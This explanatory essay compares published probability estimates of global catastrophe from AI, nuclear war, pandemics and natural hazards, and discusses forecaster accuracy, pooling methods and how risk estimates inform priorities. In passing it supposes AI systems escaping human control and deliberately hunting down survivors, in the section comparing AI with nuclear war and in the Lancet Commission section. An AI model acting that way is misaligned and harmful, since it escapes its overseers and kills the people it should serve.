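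Estimates can depend heavily on who is recruited to forecast. In the summer of 2022, while the tournament's superforecasters were settling on 9% for a global catastrophe by 2100, the forecast for a very similar question on the public site Metaculus was 30%. *The Extinction Tournament* suggests that Metaculus may attract people who already worry about existential risk. A year later, after the release of GPT-4, the Metaculus forecast had risen to 38%. When the institute went back to a few of the tournament's forecasters in May 2023, most kept their old numbers. The difference between the two groups was thus much larger than the change within either over a year of striking AI progress.

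The language models' forecasts are very close to those of the tournament's experts, at 12.3% against 12% for AI and 19% against 20% for any cause. This agreement doesn't count as independent confirmation, because published forecasts and the arguments behind them are easy to find online and the models may be repeating them. The four models are also not very independent of one another, since two (GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro) come from OpenAI and two (Fable 5.1 and Opus 5) come from Anthropic. They still disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%, a fivefold difference that the median of 6% doesn't show.

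The organisation AI Impacts has run the largest surveys of AI researchers. In late 2023 it questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. This estimate doesn't fit well in either table, because the question had no deadline and the outcome is narrower than Ord's but broader than the tournament's.

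### Estimates for smaller disasters

Some published estimates for AI are far higher. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. Assuming that governments and companies would continue their existing practices, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030. The highest figure, 21.5%, was for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design that could cause mass harm. A few months later, LEAP's experts put the chance of a catastrophe from AI as a whole at 0.3% by 2030. The Delphi estimate for dangerous capabilities alone is about 70 times as high.

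Most of the difference comes from how the studies define "catastrophic". In the Delphi study, it meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democracy. LEAP's threshold is a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million deaths. The Delphi study's financial threshold is also much easier to meet than its death threshold. It treats $100 billion as equivalent to a million deaths, which implies $100,000 per death. One of AIRO's scales for smaller incidents treats $220 billion as equivalent to 100,000 deaths, or $2.2 million per death. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent across types of harm, and that experts may have concentrated on whichever type was easiest to quantify.

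The LEAP experts also forecast a smaller disaster, which shows how the threshold affects estimates within a single panel. They gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and a 2% chance for the death of a tenth of humanity by the same year. They also gave a one-in-four chance that the smaller event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2031, which implies about a 15% chance of it happening by then. Multiplying medians is rough, but the result is in the same range as the Delphi figures, so the two groups may disagree much less than 21.5% and 0.3% suggest.

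Some difference would probably remain, partly because the Delphi figures are means, which a few very high answers can pull up, while LEAP reports medians. The assumption of existing practices also matters, but its effect is limited. When the experts assumed that people would put pragmatic safeguards in place, five risks still stayed above 10% and all 24 above 5%. Adding the 24 figures together would also be wrong, because one event can belong to several categories. For example, a terrorist attack with a biological weapon designed using AI could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

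Samotsvety's estimates use deaths alone, with a threshold of more than a million direct deaths in any single year of the next ten. Seven forecasters contributed, though not all answered every question. Some estimates combine their answers, while others, such as those for volcanoes and asteroids, come from what the group considered the best available model.

| Hazard | Chance of over a million deaths in one of the next ten years (2024) | Range |
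|---|---|---|
| War | 23% | 18% to 40% |
| Natural pandemic | 22% | 10% to 30% |
| A third world war | 12% | 5% to 40% |
| AI | 10% | 1% to 40% |
| Climate change | 2.5% | 1% to 5% |
| Biological weapons | 2.2% | 2% to 2.5% |
| Volcanic eruption | 1% | 0.2% to 2% |
| Asteroid impact | 0.02% | – |

These categories also overlap, since a world war fought partly with AI would count under three of them. The evidence behind them is very uneven. For natural pandemics, the forecasters could start from four events in the past hundred years: the influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968, HIV/AIDS and COVID-19. That rate of 4% a year gives a probability of about a third (1 − 0.96^10) over a decade. They chose a lower figure partly because medicine has improved.

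There was no such record for AI. Six forecasters gave 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The ordinary average is 17% and the median is 13%. Samotsvety instead converted each probability to odds, took the geometric mean and converted back, which gives just under 10%. This method gives more weight to very low answers than the ordinary average does. All three methods are defensible, so when forecasters disagree this much, the published figure depends noticeably on a choice of method that most readers never see.

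Even for a well-studied natural hazard, the estimated probability can be much higher when the threshold for harm is lower. Samotsvety's estimate for volcanoes is 1% per decade, about a thousand times Ord's, which comes to roughly 0.001% per decade. The two hardly conflict, because Ord was concerned with supervolcanoes, which might threaten civilisation everywhere, while Samotsvety considered the smaller and much more frequent eruptions that might kill a million people through famine or by striking near a large city.

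### Which rankings hold

Asteroids and eruptions rank at or near the bottom in every source that also covers man-made hazards. The superforecasters put the chance of all natural hazards other than disease killing a tenth of humanity at 0.05%, a sixteenth of their next-lowest figure. Their estimate for extinction from such hazards and Ord's are both at or below 0.01%, the strictest of three upper limits that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived from the length of human history, so the low ranking has some support besides opinion. The ranking is less clear-cut at lower death tolls, where Samotsvety's figure for eruptions is nearly half its figure for biological weapons.

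In these estimates, whether natural or engineered pandemics are the greater danger depends on the number of deaths considered. Samotsvety's forecasters thought a natural pandemic about ten times as likely as biological weapons to kill a million people in a year. The superforecasters thought natural and engineered pathogens almost equally likely to kill a tenth of humanity, but engineered ones more than five times as likely to cause extinction. Ord thought engineered pandemics about 330 times as likely as natural ones to cause an existential catastrophe. The 2008 survey shows a similar pattern. Its respondents thought a natural pandemic twice as likely as an engineered one to kill a million people, but half as likely to kill a billion and far less likely to kill everyone.

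In all four columns of the first table, AI is more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction. It is roughly five times as likely in three of the columns and 100 times as likely in Ord's. Hadshar writes that Ord and the superforecasters agree on the ratios between AI, nuclear and natural risks, but for AI and nuclear war they agree only that AI is the greater risk. *The Extinction Tournament* suggests that forecasters ranked AI first because it could deliberately hunt down survivors, whereas a nuclear winter could not. Some of the tournament's teams doubted that an AI would do this, since people on remote islands would pose no threat to it.

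When the threshold is lower than extinction, the estimates differ on which risk is largest. The 2008 respondents and the superforecasters both put nuclear war first, and the 2008 respondents thought it twice as likely as AI to kill a billion people. The 2026 sources have no separate figure for nuclear war, but AI accounts for about half of the LEAP experts' total for the century and about two-thirds of the language models', compared with less than a quarter of the superforecasters' total in 2022. The LEAP experts probably put AI first, since the other half of their total covers nuclear war, pandemics and everything else. It is impossible to tell from the totals whether that reflects four years of AI progress or a panel made up of AI specialists.

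Forecasters disagree about whether nuclear war or engineered pathogens pose the greater risk. Ord thought engineered pathogens were 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, and the Oxford respondents thought they were twice as likely to cause extinction. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was more than seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction. People in the tournament who gave high figures for one hazard tended to give high figures for the others too, but differences in general pessimism cannot explain the reversal, because they shift all of a person's estimates together without changing their order. Forecasters must also disagree about the hazards themselves, such as whether a pathogen could reach every isolated community or whether a nuclear winter would leave anyone able to grow food.

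## How far can the estimates be trusted?

Nobody can yet score the 2022 tournament's forecasts for 2100, but 38 of its short-term questions had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises how the participants did.

### The forecasters' record so far

Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who were as accurate as a participant at about the 3rd percentile.

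Both groups still made large mistakes, most strikingly about AI. The table shows the average probability that each group gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
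| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same rapid progress in AI drove the results on all four questions, so it is fairer to count them as one or two bad misses than as four separate ones. If the questions had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied a 1-in-32,000 chance of this combination of results. Both groups expected too much progress on climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts.

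Individual forecasters also failed to beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't occur, and the rules do well on both. A rule that always predicts no change would keep scoring well until a catastrophe happened, so failing to beat it is weak evidence about a person's ability to estimate the chance of one. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not clearly beat extending the trend.

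The correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, so short-run accuracy gives little reason to favour either high or low estimates. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

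Four months of debate didn't bring the two groups much closer either. Karger and colleagues note that this would be puzzling if the participants were patiently weighing evidence. A possible explanation is that people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially about dates so distant that nobody will confront them with the outcome. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried the others were.

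Some participants gave more mundane explanations in the online discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, citing hastily written notes, anonymous teammates and replies that took more than a week to arrive. Another commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about extinction is common. People on opposite sides of the debate over AI risk later worked together and traced much of their disagreement to broad differences in worldview.

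Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates for every risk. Their skill at predicting forecasts may be a sign of good judgement, but people with unusually high estimates who assume that others agree with them will predict badly, whether or not they are right about the risk.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Some risk estimates come from scientific calculations instead of opinion, and these can be extremely small. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a calculation gives the probability of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the statement that the argument is sound, the full probability is

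P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a safety report calculates a risk of one in a billion. The argument looks solid, with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and if there is a flaw the risk is still only 1 in 10,000. Then

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.0001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0000001

or about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure. Nearly all of the risk now comes from the possibility of a mistake. Refining the calculation until it gave one in a trillion would hardly change the total.

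The chance that the report has a serious flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The mistake can be in the theory, the model or the arithmetic. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model ignored a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected.

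One objection is that a possible flaw in an estimate makes the risk more uncertain, not higher. Ord and colleagues reply that almost any alternative to an estimate of one in a billion is higher. The same reasoning lowers estimates that are close to certainty.

For estimates between these extremes, allowing for a flawed argument can raise or lower the estimate. Ord and colleagues expect the change to be negligible, perhaps from 10% to 10.001%, but they assume flaws are rare. Arguments about future AI are much more likely to be flawed than arguments in physics. Suppose a chain of reasoning like Carlsmith's gives a 5% risk and has an even chance of being badly wrong. If the risk would be 1% when the reasoning is wrong, the overall estimate is 3%. If it would be 20%, the overall estimate is 12.5%. The result therefore depends on what someone believes about AI apart from the argument.

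Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, physicists considered whether its particle collisions might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that would convert everything it touched into the same kind of matter and eventually consume the Earth. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions in space, and if those collisions produced dangerous strangelets, the strangelets would make stars explode. One team used the observed rate of exploding stars to conclude that the risk was below two in a billion per year of operation.

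The physicists' safety argument took about 30 steps. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%. Even if only one such error in a thousand concealed a real danger, the resulting risk would be 1,500 times the team's upper limit. Max Tegmark and Bostrom did find a gap in the argument, after the collider had been running for five years. The physicists had not allowed for the fact that observers can only find themselves on planets that have survived. Correcting for this gave an upper limit on the risk of one in a trillion per year, so the gap was harmless, but nobody knew that when the collider was switched on.

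Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, objected to how the physicists interpreted their limit, which allowed a risk of up to two in 100 million over the planned ten years. With six billion people alive, a risk of that size means 120 expected deaths, which is not negligible for an experiment. If the risk were as high as the limit allowed, running the collider for 500 million years, which the team claimed the limit made safe, would have about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. Kent stresses that a limit is not an estimate, and the true risk could be zero. Another group of physicists thought the theoretical arguments against strangelets were sufficient without a limit.

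The best protection against a hidden flaw in an argument is a second argument that doesn't share its assumptions. The 2008 safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider gave two arguments about microscopic black holes, and both would have to be wrong for the danger to be real. The first was that any such black hole would evaporate at once. The second, included in case the first was wrong, was that if these black holes could consume the Earth quickly, they would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

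### How the question is asked

The wording of a question can change the answer by far more than the gap between experts and superforecasters. In surveys connected with the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. Their median answer was 5%, close to the experts' 6%. The institute then showed people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1-in-X chance". Their median answer was 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

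The answers in both pairs differ by a factor of more than half a million, so at least one format must be a poor guide to what people believe. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely may choose a small whole number when asked for a percentage, and something like lottery odds when asked for a "1-in-X" figure. The examples may also have influenced the answers, since the rarest was a 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn becomes US president. The surveys changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so they cannot separate the two effects.

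The answer options can also distort estimates. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes a 2015 survey in which the lowest available answer was 1%, labeled "No chance, almost no chance". Anyone who believed the risk was one in a million had to overstate it by a factor of 10,000. Results can be unstable even when the wording stays the same. Another researcher, Greenberg, asked an identical question in two surveys of more than 200 people each and got medians of 1% and 0.00001%.

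It is unclear how much of this applies to experienced forecasters. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on them, because most of the experts had already thought their views through and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A commenter replied that a smaller effect could still be enormous. If the "1-in-X" format lowered the superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by a factor of only a thousand, the median would fall from 0.38% to about one in 260,000.

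People may also tend to overstate tiny risks, because someone whose evidence supports a probability of 0.01% can err downwards by at most 0.01 percentage points but upwards by almost 100. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* calls this an end-of-scale effect and notes that the bias can remain when researchers combine many people's estimates.

*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends presenting small risks as frequencies with a common denominator. Readers comparing "1 in 500" with "1 in 700" may think the second risk is larger because 700 is the larger number. The superforecasters' medians for extinction are easier to compare when written as about 38 in 10,000 for AI and 7 in 10,000 for nuclear war.

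### What pooling does

Samotsvety's estimate for AI ranged from 10% to 17% depending on the pooling method, and the method matters far more when forecasters differ by factors of a thousand. Suppose five people put a risk at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The table shows three ways of pooling their forecasts, and how each result changes if one person revises their forecast.

| | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
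|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts | 12.2% | 1% | 1% |
| Highest rises from 50% to 90% | 20.2% | 1% | 1.6% |
| Lowest falls from 0.01% to one in a billion | 12.2% | 1% | 0.1% |

The mean depends mostly on the highest forecast, which contributes more than four-fifths of the original 12.2%. Samotsvety used the geometric mean of odds, which one forecaster can cut tenfold by replacing a tiny probability with a much smaller one, though nobody could have good evidence for the difference. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest forecasts are.

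In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates argues that a mean is misleading when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is 1.6%, and he thinks the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. In the forum discussion of the paper, he defends the geometric mean of odds as a default but accepts that there is a reasonable case for the simple mean.

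The case for using the mean is strong for anyone making a decision. If each of the five forecasters has a one-in-five chance of being right, the overall risk is the mean of their estimates. A single estimate of 50% then adds 10 percentage points to the overall risk, even if the other four are low. However, the mean depends on the assumption that all five deserve equal weight, and one careless or attention-seeking forecaster can greatly distort it. The median describes the typical forecaster's view well, but it can't show whether a large minority is alarmed.

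The narrow confidence intervals around the tournament's medians can also make the estimates look more certain than they are. For the superforecasters' estimate of total extinction risk, the top of the interval is only about twice the bottom. The interval covers uncertainty about what the middle forecaster in such a group would say, but not that forecaster's own uncertainty or the possibility that the whole group is wrong.

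### Should these numbers inform policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not rely on estimates of extinction risk from AI. They say that governments owe the public an explanation when they restrict people's freedom, and that nobody can give an adequate one for these estimates. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. When they reissued the essay in autumn 2026, they said that the newer estimates were no more rigorous.

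An insurer can justify its estimate of a driver's accident risk by pointing to the records of similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a large asteroid impact from thousands of small impacts and well-understood physics. Narayanan and Kapoor see no equivalent for AI, because we can't infer from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution whether people will lose control of superintelligent machines. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and their estimates vary enormously. A quarter of the tournament's AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more.

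A good track record cannot show that such judgements are reliable, they argue, because scoring rules barely penalise forecasters who overestimate rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take around a trillion forecasts to tell the two apart confidently by their Brier scores. It would take around a hundred million with a logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% about an event that then happens, so an uncertain forecaster has an incentive to overestimate.

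Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that self-selection also makes published estimates too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor trust neither group much, but they would give more weight to superforecasters than to AI experts, because earlier research found that specialists forecast less accurately than people trained to combine diverse information and limit their own biases. The 2025 results weaken the case for this preference, since the two groups were equally accurate overall and the experts were less surprised by AI progress.

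A product manager at Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that nobody can make policy without some view of the probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and they recommend policies that suit a range of possible risk levels. Both positions depend on beliefs about how much the risk would increase and what range of levels is possible. Stating these beliefs as numbers lets other people challenge them and watch how they change. On Metaculus, for example, the forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, about two weeks before the invasion.

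An example in the reply also shows, unintentionally, that numbers let readers find inconsistencies they could not find in words such as "negligible" and "unlikely". In the example, someone puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million, and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day at 1%. If the attack happened, this person would raise the risk to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already comes to one in 100,000, ten times the person's original total. The reply describes the increase as tenfold, when the figures given make it a thousandfold, so this may just be a slip.

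Consistent numbers can still be wrong, though. The invasion forecast also doesn't answer the objection about rare events, because forecasters had evidence from troop movements and diplomacy, and they learned within weeks whether they were right. The reply shows that people should state their probabilities, but not that a government should rely on those probabilities to justify a costly law.

People still disagree about how to act without a trustworthy number. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A reader of their essay asked why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. They answered that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict people's freedom. This is a political principle, and someone who puts the burden on the companies building the technology could accept everything they say about the estimates and still favour restrictions.

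### Forecasts from language models

The argument about track records also applies to forecasts by AI. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a test that continually adds questions about events 7 to 180 days ahead, so that models cannot have learned the answers in training. The best model in the 2024 results had an average Brier score of 0.123, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% to everything, but was behind the superforecasters. In November 2025, *AIA Forecaster* claimed that its system had matched them. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, an AI model matched the superforecasters in July 2026.

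This is good evidence that language models can forecast ordinary events over the next few months, but much weaker evidence for their forecasts on the AIRO dashboard, which cover catastrophes as far ahead as 2100. Suppose 10 of 1,000 benchmark questions concern one-in-a-million events, and a model gives each of them a probability of 1%. Those probabilities are 10,000 times too high, but if none of the events happens, the model's average Brier score gets worse by only 0.000001. The confidence interval around the best score in 2024 ran from 0.117 to 0.129, a range about 12,000 times as wide as that difference.

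A model that fully matched the superforecasters would still be only as skilled as they are, and in the tournament people's short-run accuracy was unrelated to their estimates of long-run risk. Estimates from two of AIRO's models for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 differ fivefold, and no score on six-month questions could show which is closer to the truth.

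## How does a probability become a priority?

Deciding which danger deserves attention first requires more than a trustworthy probability. The choice also depends on how much harm the event would do, how far extra effort would reduce the risk, and which other dangers would remain.

### Expected loss and extra effort

The expected loss from a hazard is its probability multiplied by the harm it would do. A 10% chance of a disaster that kills 10 million people has an expected loss of one million lives. A 1% chance of a disaster that kills 800 million has an expected loss of eight million, so by this measure the less likely disaster is the bigger problem.

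A risk's priority depends partly on how much more money would reduce it. For example, a foundation with enough money for one more project might have to choose between two equally bad catastrophes, one with a probability of 5% and the other 0.5%. Spending the money on the likelier one would cut that risk by a thousandth, or 0.005 percentage points. Spending it on the less likely one would cut that risk by a fiftieth, or 0.01 points, which does twice as much good even though the risk is ten times smaller. If the likelier catastrophe were three times as bad as the other, it would be the better choice.

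People rarely know these fractions, so they estimate them indirectly. Charities and researchers in the effective altruism movement ask about a problem's scale (how much good it would do to solve it), its tractability (how much of it extra effort would solve) and its neglectedness (how little effort it already receives). The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt gave the three terms definitions that multiply together:

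good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The intermediate quantities cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar. Neglectedness can vary enormously. An extra $1 million is a 0.01% increase for a field that spends $10 billion a year, but a 10% increase for one that spends $10 million. If a given percentage increase solves the same share of either problem, the money solves a thousand times as large a share in the smaller field. Ord's example in *The Precipice* is the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, which had an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant.

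When one field is a thousand times more neglected than another, that difference can outweigh a lot of doubt about the probabilities, such as the roughly eightfold gap between the tournament's experts and superforecasters on extinction from AI. But a field may be small because earlier attempts failed, or because nobody has thought of anything useful to do. A first million dollars may also achieve nothing if the work needs a laboratory that costs fifty million. And the formula loses its meaning when people score each term from one to ten and add the scores, because the terms cancel only when multiplied.

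Other things being equal, Ord would also give priority to risks that are soon, sudden and sharp. People can leave a distant risk to successors who will know more about it, and they can respond to a slow disaster while it unfolds. A sharp risk is one where smaller disasters are unlikely to come first and prompt a response.

### Combining risks

The combined risk of two independent catastrophes is less than the sum of their probabilities. If the risks are 10% and 20%, the chance of avoiding both is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, so the total risk is 28%. Removing the 10% risk lowers the total by 8 percentage points, to 20%, while removing the 20% risk lowers it by 18 points, to 10%. The larger risk is twice the size of the smaller, but removing it lowers the total by 2.25 times as much.

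Preventing one catastrophe helps only if no other happens anyway, which matters most when one risk is very large. If two independent risks have probabilities of 10% and 90%, the chance that at least one happens is 91%. Removing the smaller risk lowers that chance by only 1 percentage point, while removing the larger lowers it by 81. Removing both lowers it by 91 points, more than the two separate reductions combined, because removing either risk makes removing the other more valuable.

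Preventing one catastrophe reduces total risk by less when another is likely to happen anyway, but at most published estimates this effect is small. Ord gives 3.3% for engineered pandemics and 10% for AI. If the two were independent and there were no other risks, preventing the pandemics would reduce total risk by 3 percentage points instead of 3.3. Someone who put the risk from AI at 90% would have a reason to neglect pandemics even if they accepted Ord's estimate for them, because preventing them would reduce total risk by only a third of a point.

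The two risks may not be independent. If the 10% catastrophe could occur only in circumstances where the 20% one would also occur, the total risk would be 20%, and eliminating the smaller risk would not reduce it. If the two could never occur together, the total would be 30%. Real risks are probably closer to the first case than to the second, because societies that handle one technology carelessly will probably handle others carelessly too.

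### Great-power war as a risk factor

Some conditions raise the risk from many hazards at once. Ord measures how much such a factor contributes by comparing two conditional probabilities:

P(catastrophe | factor at its present level) − P(catastrophe | factor at its minimum)

Ord's main example is war between great powers. Its "present level" is today's chance of such a war over the coming century, and its minimum is a century in which people somehow know that the great powers will not fight. Ord guesses that about a tenth of all existential risk would disappear in that case, or about 1.7 percentage points of his one-in-six total. That is far more than the 0.1% he gives for nuclear war or for climate change, and it would still be more if either estimate were ten times too low. Only AI, engineered pandemics and his two catch-all categories, for unforeseen and other man-made dangers, have higher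 estimates on his list.

The difference arises because war could lead to disaster in several ways. A war could turn nuclear, but even the fear of war could drive governments to develop new weapons, including pathogens, or to rush powerful AI systems into use before they were safe. That fear would also make governments less willing to cooperate on shared dangers. Preventing war reduces all of these risks, including ones nobody has yet thought of, whereas a programme against one named hazard does not address the others.

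The extra risk that Ord's guess implies for a century with a great-power war depends on how likely such a war is. If the chance of one this century were 40%, a figure chosen only for illustration, his guess would imply an existential risk of 15% in a century without a war and about 19% in a century with one. The average of these two risks, weighted by the chance of each kind of century, is his total of just under 17%.

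The estimates for AI, pandemics and nuclear war already include this contribution, so listing it as a separate hazard would count it twice. The two probabilities are harder to estimate than the risk from a single hazard because one of them describes a world nobody has observed. A century without war might be safer partly because its leaders were more sensible, and preventing the war would not make leaders more sensible.

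A large contribution also doesn't mean that extra effort will achieve much. Foreign ministries and armies already spend vast sums trying to avoid or deter war, so the problem is much less neglected than most named hazards. A project that removed a thousandth of the factor's contribution would reduce existential risk by 0.0017 points, less than either option open to the foundation with one more project to fund. Decisions at the margin depend on how fast the risk falls when the factor moves slightly from its present level, a point Ord also makes.

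### Risk registers and the RAND assessment

Governments mostly rank risks on a grid. The UK's 2023 National Risk Register describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each of 89 risks and plots most of them by likelihood and impact, both on five-level scales. The lowest likelihood level covers anything below 0.2%, and the highest covers anything above 25%. A pandemic is in the highest impact level and the second-highest likelihood level, 5% to 25% over five years.

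The grid is a reasonable tool for emergency planners, who need to know whether to prepare for floods, power cuts or mass casualties, but it is poorly suited to comparing catastrophes. The highest level of impact begins at about 1,000 deaths, so a disaster that kills 2,000 people can share a box with one that kills everyone in the country. The lowest level of likelihood includes both a 1 in 1,000 chance and a 1 in 10 million chance. Two hazards in the same box can therefore have expected losses that differ by a factor of many millions. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that such grids can even give the higher rating to the smaller of two risks. The short period also hides dangers that grow over decades. The 2023 register treated AI as a "chronic" risk, outside the grid.

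The United States has tried a broader approach. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required federal officials to assess risks that could seriously harm or set back civilisation worldwide. RAND, a non-profit research organisation, carried out the assessment for the Department of Homeland Security. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers six hazards: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, severe pandemics, supervolcanoes, and rapid and severe climate change. The researchers concluded that the overall risk had grown in recent years and would probably keep growing over the next decade, mainly because of human activity.

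The RAND researchers also identified four influences common to the hazards: the pace and nature of technological change, the maturity of global governance, failures of human development, and interactions among the hazards themselves. These resemble Ord's risk factors, but the researchers did not estimate how much each contributes. An official could use the assessment to argue for stronger international institutions, but not to decide how to divide a budget between those institutions and, say, vaccine research.

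### The Lancet Commission's 17 threats

The most recent institutional comparison measures the harm from nuclear war and smoking in the same unit, the disability-adjusted life-year (DALY), which is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. It comes from the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, a group of 35 specialists convened by the medical journal *The Lancet*, which presented its report in Berlin on 11 October 2026. For scale, Anderson (2026) reports in *Is The World Ending?* that COVID-19 caused about 500 million DALYs.

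According to the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*, the Commission assessed threats by "amenable" DALYs rather than total harm. Amenable DALYs are the difference in health loss between a plausible worst future and a plausible best one from 2025 to 2100. Fifteen threats exceed one billion amenable DALYs. The other two, nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI, have a separate category because the Commission thinks they could cause human extinction by 2100. "Malicious use" is a misleading label, since Infobae's *La humanidad todavía tiene capacidad de actuar* (2026) lists three routes to disaster from AI, including losing control of autonomous systems.

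The table gives some of the estimates. The uncertainty ranges come from *Dall’obesità alla guerra nucleare*, an article on the Italian blog beppegrillo.it.

| Threat | Avoidable loss, 2025–2100 (billion DALYs) | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
| Obesity, poor diet and inactivity | 23.1 | 19.5 to 26.9 |
| Low educational attainment | 16.1 | 12.2 to 22.8 |
| Income inequality | 13.8 | 6.47 to 28.8 |
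| Malicious AI | 10.4 | 0 to 15.6 |
| Nuclear conflict | 9.35 | 0 to 24.5 |
| Poor mental health | 9.35 | 6.34 to 13 |
| Unhealthy ageing | 8.26 | 6.38 to 10.6 |
| Climate change | 1.89 | – |

Nuclear conflict and poor mental health have the same central estimate. Poor mental health is already causing harm every year, and the range for it is fairly narrow. A nuclear war will most likely not happen, but if it did, it could cause far more harm than the average suggests. A government concerned only with expected loss would give the two equal priority, while one that especially wants to avoid ruin would give nuclear conflict higher priority.

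The estimate for AI depends heavily on whose forecast is used. The Commission had no past event to extrapolate from, so it drew on the 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at about 0.4% and AI specialists put it at 3%. The Commission forecasts that world population will peak at about 9.5 billion in 2064, according to the beppegrillo.it article. If extinction came then, and people had an average of 40 healthy years left, the loss would be 380 billion DALYs. A 3% chance of that loss is about 11 billion DALYs, close to the Commission's estimate of 10.4 billion, while a 0.4% chance is about 1.5 billion, less than the estimate for climate change. This check is rough, and the match with 10.4 billion may be a coincidence, because the Commission's estimate also includes lesser disasters. But it suggests that the choice of forecasters could move AI from near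 the top of the table to the bottom.

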